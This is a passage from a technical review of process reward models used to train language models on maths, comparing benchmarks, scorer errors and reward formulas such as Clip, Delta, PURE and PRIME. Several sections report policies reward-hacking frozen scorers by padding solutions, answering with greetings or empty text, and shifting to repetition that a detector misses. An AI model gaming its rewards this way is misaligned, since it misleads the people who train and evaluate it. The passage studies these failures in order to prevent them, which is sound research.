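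A PRM returns numbers, so locating an error requires a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. In the mask problem, the invented scores of 0.97, 0.15 and 0.20 put the error at step 2, but so would scores of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. F1 therefore doesn't measure the distances between scores, although Razin and colleagues' theorems showed that the policy learns from them.

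Judges also have an advantage in this test because they see the whole solution before they assess its first step. *GPRM* (2026) uses this by having its judge check whether later steps make reasonable use of the current one. A conventional PRM cannot take later steps into account because it reads from left to right. In reinforcement learning, a judge keeps this advantage if it scores finished rollouts.

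*PRMBench* (2025) labels every step and divides its 6,216 cases into three groups. Simplicity covers redundant and circular steps, soundness covers false or inconsistent ones, and sensitivity covers missing conditions and misleading statements. A true but redundant step counts as bad in PRMBench but would not count as an error in ProcessBench. The overall PRMScore combines performance on good and bad steps. Bao and colleagues report that GPT-4o scores 66.8 overall, with 59.7 for simplicity, 70.9 for soundness and 75.8 for sensitivity. One subtest, on problems with several valid solutions, raises the sensitivity score because most scorers get more than 98 on it. Without that subtest, GPT-4o's sensitivity score would be 64.1.

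PRMScore also depends on a labelling convention, which treats only the faulty steps themselves as wrong. *LeanPRM* points out that this penalizes a scorer that follows the DeepMind rule of marking every step from the first error onward as wrong.

### Scores in 2026

In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues compared many scorers on ProcessBench in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* and trained their own judge with GRPO. The judge writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then classifies the whole solution as correct or incorrect. The reward depends only on this final verdict, so training needed no step labels, just 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. The table adds the PRM of Bao and colleagues, which also learned from outcomes alone.

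| Scorer | Kind | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | prompted judge | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained by Fan and colleagues | trained judge | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | prompted judge | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted judge | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | trained judge | 77.6 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | PRM | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before that training | prompted judge | 60.3 |
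| PRM of Bao and colleagues, 4B | PRM | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | trained judge | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 |

Judges hold the top four places, but both kinds of scorer have results near 78 and near 60, so the kind of scorer doesn't determine the result. The leader, o1-mini, is a model from 2024, and its figure is identical to the one in the original ProcessBench paper, so it may have been tested with a different prompt and settings from the newer models. Stronger general models have also come out since September.

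Written reasoning helps on this test. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter judge had an F1 of 63.8 before training when it reasoned first, and 47.5 when it gave its labels directly. Training added 13.9 points with reasoning and 0.7 without. However, rewarding only the final verdict risks teaching the judge to guess the outcome without checking the steps. This seems to have happened with an older 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on the verdict rose quickly while its F1 peaked early and then fell.

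A large gain in a judge's F1 can bring only a small gain in its ability to select correct solutions, even when the policy is fixed. Training raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 25 points. Fan and colleagues then used this judge to choose among eight solutions from a fixed 7-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy, averaged over five maths sets, was 72.8% with the untrained judge and 73.3% with the trained one. Majority voting reached 67.8% and a perfect selector would have reached 78.1%, so a larger gain was possible. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting wrong steps and recognising right answers as separate abilities, which is consistent with this result.

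The scores don't carry over to other kinds of task either. On AgentProcessBench, which uses trajectories from tool-using agents, the same training raised the share of correctly located first errors from 43.7% to only 49.1%.

### Which mistakes do the most harm

F1 gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that a policy suffers much more from missed errors. Their figures for steps on PRMBench show that PRMs mostly err in that direction:

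| Scorer | Kind | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 79% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 69% | 5% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | trained judge | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 42% | 17% |
| GenPRM-7B | trained judge | 26% | 48% |

They attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, so a model that tends to predict "correct" achieves a low loss.

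PRISM trains an existing PRM further on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. The loss is $-\log\sigma(r^{+} - r^{-})$, where $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the scores of the correct and wrong steps and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. To get more wrong steps without new labels, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and presents it as the next one. For a quadratic equation, that could mean stating the final root before any algebra. Such a step may be true, so this data may also teach the PRM to penalize a policy for skipping unnecessary steps.

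PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted from 69% to 47%, and raised the share of correct steps that it rejected from about 5% to 13%. F1 on ProcessBench changed little, rising by 0.6 on GSM8K, staying level on MATH and falling by one to two points on the olympiad-level sets. On MATH, the PRM located 72.6% of the errors, up from 67.0%, but accepted 82.0% of the error-free solutions, down from 91.1%.

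The argument that missed errors matter more rests on a theorem about Best-of-N, where a scorer picks one of $N$ samples from a policy that stays the same. If a share $p$ of the samples is right, and the scorer accepts every right sample and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, accuracy for large $N$ approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, this limit is 46% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 81% for $\alpha = 0.1$, and more samples can't raise it. If the scorer instead rejects some correct samples but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, but more slowly.

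The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where training changes $p$. In that setting, random false positives and random false negatives weaken the signal equally, because they reduce the slope of the average reward against $p$ by the same amount. The asymmetry returns only when errors follow a pattern. If one kind of wrong step always passes, the policy learns to produce it, but if one kind of correct step always fails, the policy can still learn other correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues also note that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each step by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring a wrong step 0.9 instead of 0.1 makes this factor about 3,000 times larger. But scoring a correct step 0.1 instead of 0.9 shrinks the factor just as much, so the formula supports their view only where the policy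 has other correct steps available.

The PRISM paper tested its improved PRM as a reward by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, once against the original PRM and once against the improved one. Accuracy with the improved PRM was higher on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%), the AMC competition problems (9.6% against 3.6%) and MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%). It was slightly lower on two other sets, and both policies scored zero on AIME problems. The difference on GSM8K is large, but all the scores are low. The improved PRM was the better reward in this setup, but the comparison doesn't show that either PRM improved the policy, because it leaves out the untrained policy. It also leaves out a policy trained on answer checks.

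### A test that predicted the kind of failure

Finding out which scorer errors harm training requires knowing the true quality of every rollout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can calculate that quality. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy explains a decision by naming the features behind it, and an exact calculation shows which features actually determined the outcome.

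One study built several imperfect scorers and first tested each on prepared explanations, including good ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with irrelevant features. It measured selection error, which is the probability that a scorer gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with a tie counting as half. It then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each scorer for 150 steps and tracked the true score.

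Training on the exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One imperfect scorer checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize superfluous features. Its selection error was 0.208, and it scored explanations too high on average. The policy trained against it learned to add unnecessary features, and one late explanation named eight where three mattered. By the end of the run, the explanations scored 0.940 on this scorer, while their exact score had dropped to 0.667. A language-model judge had a selection error of 0.090 on the training tasks and scored slightly too low on average. The policy trained against it reached an exact score of 0.865, about the same as training on the exact score, though this was a single run.

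For the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, scorers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). This supports Agrawal and colleagues' view. However, Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, added random false positives and false negatives to the rewards for GSM8K problems and found that the false negatives did more damage. The two findings are compatible if leniency is dangerous only when the errors follow a pattern.

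The preliminary test predicted the kind of failure but not its size. When the team repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, padding appeared again, but the true score fell by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original run. None of the explanations they tried accounted for the difference.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

A higher score on fixed data can even go with worse training results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two short stories, then used the judges to train policies. Their reference for quality was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the reference model's labels for about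 21,800 pairs of human-written stories.

Each judge size had two versions. The answer-only judge gives its verdict immediately and was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct verdicts. The reasoning judge generates reasoning before its verdict and was trained by GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict. On held-out pairs, the reasoning judge was more accurate at every size.

The team trained the policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with online direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt, the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one. Over about 460 training steps, the reference judge compared stories from successive versions of the policies, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

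The answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
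| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points means winning about two comparisons in three. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero, but they account only for variation from resampling the stored comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so the intervals do not measure how much a second run would differ.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for the other policies. The clearest case is a 4-billion-parameter policy with a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the ratings moved in opposite directions, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models that return a number. With the same size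 of judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, perhaps because a stronger policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

Another experiment compared successive versions of one reasoning judge. Its accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. However, the 250-step version trained a better policy than the more accurate 300-step version.

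Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Among the reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (peaks of 1,507 and 1,451).

Raychev and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A wrong verdict changes the DPO update by an amount that depends on the pair of stories, so two judges with the same error rate can change a policy in different ways. The trainer also shows the judge each pair in both orders and discards the pair if the verdicts cancel out, so the judge affects which pairs the policy learns from. They did not measure how much either effect contributed.

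These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge a worse reward. The reasoning and answer-only judges were also trained with different methods, and the experiment can't separate the effects of reasoning and training method. The reference judge was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. Yang and colleagues call it circular to evaluate a policy with a judge from the same model family as the judge that trained it. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories in two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The experiment also used creative writing, and the judges gave one verdict on each pair of whole stories, so the reversal may not extend to scoring steps in mathematics.

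Other work points to the same weak link between benchmark rank and usefulness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three preference benchmarks with how the policies they produced with PPO ranked. The rank correlations for the three benchmarks were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 means identical order. These reward models, too, scored whole responses. The PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which scores steps, locates errors less well than supervised PRMs but still gave good results in training.

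Arunkumar and colleagues' test could reveal the weakness for padding because it included padded explanations. Raychev and colleagues tested their judges on stories written by people, which were unlike those the policies came to write. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best version of the policy began with the same line. A fixed test measures how well a scorer finds errors in existing text, and it can cover exploits that its makers anticipate. But the text a policy writes after hundreds of updates against a particular scorer doesn't exist until the run produces it. Measuring the scorer on that text requires sampling rollouts during training and checking them with something other than the scorer.

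## Training experiments with a frozen process reward model

A frozen PRM stays fixed during training while the policy learns to raise the PRM's scores. In most published runs, accuracy improves at first, but the scores keep rising after accuracy stalls or falls. By then, the policy may be padding its solutions, repeating itself or writing almost nothing. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a frozen PRM's step scores, without checking the final answers. The reward rose quickly, but the solutions became long and repetitive and accuracy on MATH-500 fell.

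This pattern can come from distribution shift, which makes the PRM's scores less accurate, or from a badly formed return, which does damage even when the scores are accurate. The return of a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the solution, and the training algorithm uses it to determine how strongly to reinforce the step. If the formula for the return favours long solutions, the policy will learn to write them. Retraining the PRM on new rollouts can correct its scores but does not change the formula.

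### Needless steps, Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed how much the reward formula alone can harm training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM was the same size as the policy and was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, with eight completions per step.

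On a problem about finding the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps shrank to single words and emoji. The return for the whole solution was 146, so getting the right answer hardly mattered.

The opening steps scored high because Monte Carlo labels count a step as good if it doesn't reduce the chance of success, and a vague remark doesn't. The PRM rated the nonsense steps at the end as poor, giving them only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score increased the sum.

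The team confirmed this by altering solutions by hand. Adding lines such as "Step done" to a finished solution, or repeating one of its middle steps, raised its return far above that of the original. Two common countermeasures, a penalty for each step and division by the number of steps, still left some forms of repetition with an advantage.

Their own remedies put an upper limit on the return. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

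$$r^{\text{Clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

No step can then add to the return, so padding cannot help. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, and gives the last step nothing because the answer check already covers it:

$$r^{\text{Delta}}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K.\end{cases}$$

When the algorithm adds up these rewards, the later scores cancel and every step except the last has its own score as its return. Here are the returns for the mask solution with "two days in a day", using the invented scores from before, a threshold of 0.5 and no answer check:

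| | Step 1 | Step 2 (the nonsense) | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Return, plain sum | 1.32 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Return with Clip | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| Return with Delta | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0 |

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee of preserving the optimal policy, because the total reward still depends on the PRM's score for each solution's first step. A policy could therefore gain reward by opening with a step that the PRM overrates. That gain is at most 1, and a correct answer earns 5, so a wrong solution can never outscore a correct one.

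The team compared the formulas on the MATH test set, with the policy always choosing its most probable next token:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Answer check only | 30.6% |
| + PRM scores, summed | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| + PRM scores, normalized | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| + PRM scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| + PRM scores with Delta | 30.7% |
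| + PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The normalized version, which follows *DeepSeekMath*, only delayed the collapse. The PRM was trained the same way in every row, so the formula must explain most of the difference between 11% and 31%. A bounded return stopped the PRM from doing harm, but the PRM added little to the answer check, which was already available for every problem. Across six Qwen models, adding the PRM with Clip and Delta changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points. When the policies sampled their answers at random instead, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points.

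### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

A PRM should be more useful when answers are unknown, so Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained policies on step scores alone. Their PRM was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and had an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench. They trained the policies on about 8,000 MATH problems using RLOO, which resembles GRPO but compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

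The paper shows how summing scores fails in one real rollout, in which the policy had to rotate a complex number about a point. The first three of its nine steps only introduced the problem and the plan, and they scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The fourth step began the solution and scored 0.90. The fifth contained a calculation error and scored −0.53 (this PRM can give negative scores), and three of the remaining four steps also scored below zero. Summing from each step to the end gives returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the first three steps and a negative return for every later step, including the fourth, despite its high score. The update therefore makes introductions more likely and attempts at a solution less likely, and enough of these updates produce a policy that states a plan without carrying it out.

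When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest step score. The method in *Stop Summation*, called PURE, brings this rule into training. If step $w$ has the lowest score of $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Take four invented scores, with a mistake at step 3:

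| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Return, sum | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Return, minimum | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

With the sum, even the mistaken step has a positive return, because the score of the good step after it outweighs its own. With the minimum, the mistaken step and the steps before it have negative returns, and the step after it has a return of zero. This penalizes steps 1 and 2 although they are sound, as an answer check would if the final answer were wrong. Padding the solution with two more introductory steps, each scored 0.8, would raise its summed return from 1.5 to 3.1 but leave the minimum at −0.4.

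The change takes only a few lines of code. Before the usual summation, PURE multiplies each score by a weight,

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

which concentrates on the lowest score when the temperature $T$ is small. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the four scores above become almost exactly 0, 0, −0.4 and 0, and adding them up from each step to the end gives the last row of the table. An earlier blog post on the project by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explains why they didn't multiply the scores instead. A product can't handle negative scores, and it shrinks towards zero as solutions get longer.

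On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum score instead was stable for more than 200 steps. Both runs used the same PRM and initial policy, so the early collapse came from how the return was computed, not from distribution shift.

The following averages over five benchmarks all use the minimum wherever a PRM is involved:

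| Policy | Before training | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM + answer check on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

These figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they leave out any later decline. The 53.3% also depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The combined reward reached 82.5% there, while the other two each reached 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.0% with the combined reward, 45.4% with the PRM alone and 45.3% with the answer check alone. The gain in speed is more impressive, since runs with a PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps as runs with the answer check alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

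### What the minimum leaves open

Cheng and colleagues found that every run trained on the PRM alone still ended in reward hacking. The policy learned to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. In the main run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the hacking began at step 270, when the PRM's score rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply.

They attribute this to the PRM's left-to-right reading. Its score for a greeting can't take into account that no solution follows, and a greeting contains no mathematical error. Using the minimum also contributes, because adding a step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged but can never raise it. One harmless line is therefore safer than a real attempt. Clip creates a similar incentive because its highest possible return is zero. In Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the answer check counteracted this incentive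 by rewarding only solutions that reached the right answer.

The baseline can also encourage the policy to use fewer steps. One version of PURE subtracted the average step score of the other rollouts at every step. Solutions with more steps therefore incurred more subtractions, and the policy learned to write everything as one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Calculating the baseline for each token, and dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual length, removed the problem. Liu and colleagues list both extremely few steps and needless steps as typical ways policies exploit reward models in maths.

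Adding the answer check on a random tenth of the problems, about 800 of them, removed the reward for empty responses. In the blog post, Cheng and colleagues report 500 stable training steps with this mixture. But in another run with this mixture, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. At step 361, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions, which the answer check accepted because they still ended in the right answer. By step 365, the run had collapsed. Using a repetition detector to mark such solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

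Cheng and colleagues think the PRM did not detect the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it, which would be a case of distribution shift. They did not test this explanation, for example by adding repetitive solutions to the training data.

Other bounded returns are possible. In the method that Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose, the reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is where the solution first goes irreparably wrong, given that it was still sound before. The step's reward is $\log(1-h_t)$, which is never positive. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability of a right answer:

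$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log(1-h_t) = \log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

Repeating a step can't increase this sum. Without an answer check, training with the new reward model gave 77.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary PRM and 76.0% for PURE. A policy trained only on answer checks reached 76.2%. The new reward model and the ordinary PRM had the same base model and training data, and both stayed frozen, so freezing didn't make the ordinary PRM's failure unavoidable. But the two differ in both what they learned to predict and how their rewards add up, and the experiment can't separate those effects.

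### The same solutions with different labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also uses PURE as a fixed setup for comparing PRMs. It keeps PURE's minimum-form return, training problems and algorithm, uses the same settings for all runs, and varies only the source of the reward. It compares two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained on solutions from PRM800K. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels, while the unsupervised PRM had neither step labels nor reference answers.

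To train the PRM without labels, the team showed the underlying language model about 13 solutions at a time, with a plus or minus sign after each step marking a proposed position for the first error. The probabilities the model assigned to those signs measured how plausible the proposed positions were. The team used reinforcement learning to train the PRM to propose plausible positions. Scoring several solutions together made the judgments more reliable, but it favoured placing the error at the same point in every solution, which the team had to correct for.

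The supervised and unsupervised PRMs were about equally good at choosing among eight solutions from a fixed policy, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1% on three benchmarks. But when the supervised PRM was used as the reward, training collapsed in under 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and lasted several hundred for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With the unsupervised PRM as the reward, both policies completed all 532 iterations with no sign of reward hacking.

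The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs, usually three. "Check" means the answer check, which covers a tenth of the problems when combined with a PRM. An asterisk means that at least one run did not last until the end of training, so the results come from the last checkpoint before reward hacking.

| Policy | Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
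|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | check only | 80.1 ± 0.8 | 35.9 ± 0.4 | 41.8 ± 0.4 |
| | supervised PRM, with or without check | collapsed too early to test | – | – |
| | unsupervised PRM | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 37.9 ± 1.0 | 42.1 ± 1.3 |
| | unsupervised PRM + check | 82.1 ± 1.3 | 36.3 ± 2.2 | 43.8 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | check only | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 26.0 ± 0.2 | 33.5 ± 1.0 |
| | supervised PRM* | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 35.0 ± 1.0 |
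| | supervised PRM + check* | 74.4 ± 1.2 | 28.7 ± 1.3 | 36.3 ± 0.6 |
| | unsupervised PRM | 73.5 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 0.8 | 36.6 ± 0.6 |
| | unsupervised PRM + check | 74.3 ± 0.5 | 31.5 ± 0.8 | 35.8 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | check only | 74.1 ± 0.8 | 34.2 ± 1.0 | 34.8 ± 1.0 |
| | supervised PRM | collapsed too early to test | – | – |
| | supervised PRM + check* | 75.4 ± 0.0 | 29.4 ± 4.7 | 36.9 ± 0.4 |
| | unsupervised PRM* | 73.2 ± 0.4 | 35.0 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 1.1 |
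| | unsupervised PRM + check* | 73.2 ± 1.4 | 35.8 ± 0.6 | 35.7 ± 1.9 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the supervised PRM had raised accuracy about as much as the unsupervised one by the last usable checkpoint, except on Minerva Math. The two PRMs differed mainly in how long their signal remained useful. To benefit from the supervised PRM, a developer would have to notice the collapse and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

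The answer check on a tenth of the problems protected less against reward hacking than Cheng and colleagues had found. Every policy trained with the supervised PRM eventually hacked it, with or without the check, and in one run the smallest policy collapsed earlier with the check than without it. The team suggests that giving the check more weight or applying it to more problems might help.

Human labels don't always lead to such a rapid collapse either. PURE's own PRM was also trained on the PRM800K labels, and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it lasted 270 steps. That PRM had a smaller base model, specialized in maths, and the learning rate was half as high. Either difference could have affected the timing, so the figure of "under 50 iterations" shouldn't be generalized to all PRMs trained on human labels.

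Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both PRMs. With the supervised PRM, the policy collapsed at around iteration 30 and began to return empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM rewarded with about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, the policy collapsed less severely, at around iteration 100. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$, it explained that the definition of absolute value leads to two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and stopped there. The PRM gave this response 0.99. That score is accurate for the step, which is correct, but using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't penalize a solution for ending too soon.

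The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training method, since the supervised one imitated labels and the unsupervised one learned by reinforcement. To separate these factors, the team used the unsupervised PRM to label the PRM800K solutions and then trained a third PRM on those labels by supervised learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with this third PRM, the empty responses disappeared, but the policy wrote its whole solution as one long step, which they still count as reward hacking. This suggests that the weakness the policy exploits depends mainly on the labels. The paper doesn't identify which feature of the human labels leads to empty responses.

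These experiments show that the return and the labels can each cause or prevent a collapse, but they do not isolate the effect of distribution shift. The supervised and unsupervised PRMs were trained on the same solutions and scored the same initial policies, so the policies' text was equally far from both PRMs' training data at the start. Yet training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 iterations with one PRM and ran to the end with the other.

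### Looking for distribution shift

A team could isolate distribution shift by saving rollouts throughout a run, having people check the steps, and measuring whether the frozen PRM's error rate rises. None of the papers discussed here reports this. A less direct test is to use the same PRM to train several policies whose writing differs from the PRM's training data by varying amounts.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, come close to this with one of their baselines. They averaged the step scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had learned from solutions by Qwen models, and added a weighted average to the answer check. They compared this mixture with GRPO on the answer check alone, using average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

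| Policy | Before training | Answer check only | Answer check + PRM average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% |

The PRM lowered accuracy for all three policies, and by far the most for Llama, the only one outside the Qwen family. Llama's larger drop is consistent with distribution shift, but Llama also started with the lowest accuracy and was not a specialized maths model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift.

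Averaging also has a weakness, because a policy can offset a bad step by adding easy ones. Three steps scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.1 average 0.70, and adding six more steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.82. Ye and colleagues saw solutions grow uncontrollably long and repetitive in these runs. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, replacing the PRM with a smaller, weaker one gave an average of 47.5%, almost the same as before, which also suggests that the accuracy of the scores wasn't the main limitation.

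Diffusion language models present a larger mismatch from the start. They begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds, in no fixed order, so their unfinished text looks nothing like the left-to-right solutions on which PRMs learn. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested a frozen 7-billion-parameter PRM as a baseline for its own method. The baseline inserted a step marker after every 16 rounds and used the average PRM score as an extra reward for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model.

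The PRM often failed to return a valid number, probably because its input is supposed to have clearly separated steps, and the team replaced those results with zeros. During training on MATH, the PRM's score rose steadily as accuracy fell. Even at the best checkpoint, accuracy was lower with the PRM than without it: 30.8% versus 33.2% for outputs of 128 tokens, 36.0% versus 37.2% for 256, and 36.0% versus 39.2% for 512. On GSM8K, results with the PRM were slightly worse at two lengths and slightly better at the third.

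Unfamiliar input clearly made this PRM unreliable, but the input was already unfamiliar at the first update, so the experiment can't show how much worse the scores got as the policy changed. The invalid results and the zeros that replaced them would have disrupted training even if the policy's writing had stayed the same.

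## Training experiments that update the reward model or tie it to the answer

Developers mainly deal with a PRM that goes out of date by retraining it during the run on the policy's latest rollouts, or by keeping it frozen and using the answer check to limit what it can reward. With retraining, the policy learns to write what the PRM scores highly while the PRM learns from what the policy writes, so both could drift away from correct reasoning unless training also uses an independent measure of correctness. Most experiments so far use the answer check as that measure.

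### PRIME: a PRM that learns from outcomes alone

An ordinary PRM needs new step labels every time it retrains, which is too expensive to do throughout a run. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoided this with a method called PRIME. It uses a kind of PRM from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that learns only from whether final answers are right. This PRM is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. The reward for token $y_t$ compares the probability that $\pi_\phi$ gives the token with the probability from a fixed reference model:

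$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The token rewards add up to a total for the solution. A logistic function turns the total into a predicted probability that the answer is right, and the PRM learns by comparing this prediction with the result of the answer check. PRIME sets $\beta$ to 0.05, so a token gets a reward of 0.035 if its probability under the PRM is twice its probability under the reference model. If a solution contains 20 such tokens and the two models give the same probability for each remaining token, the total is 0.69 and the predicted probability is 67%.

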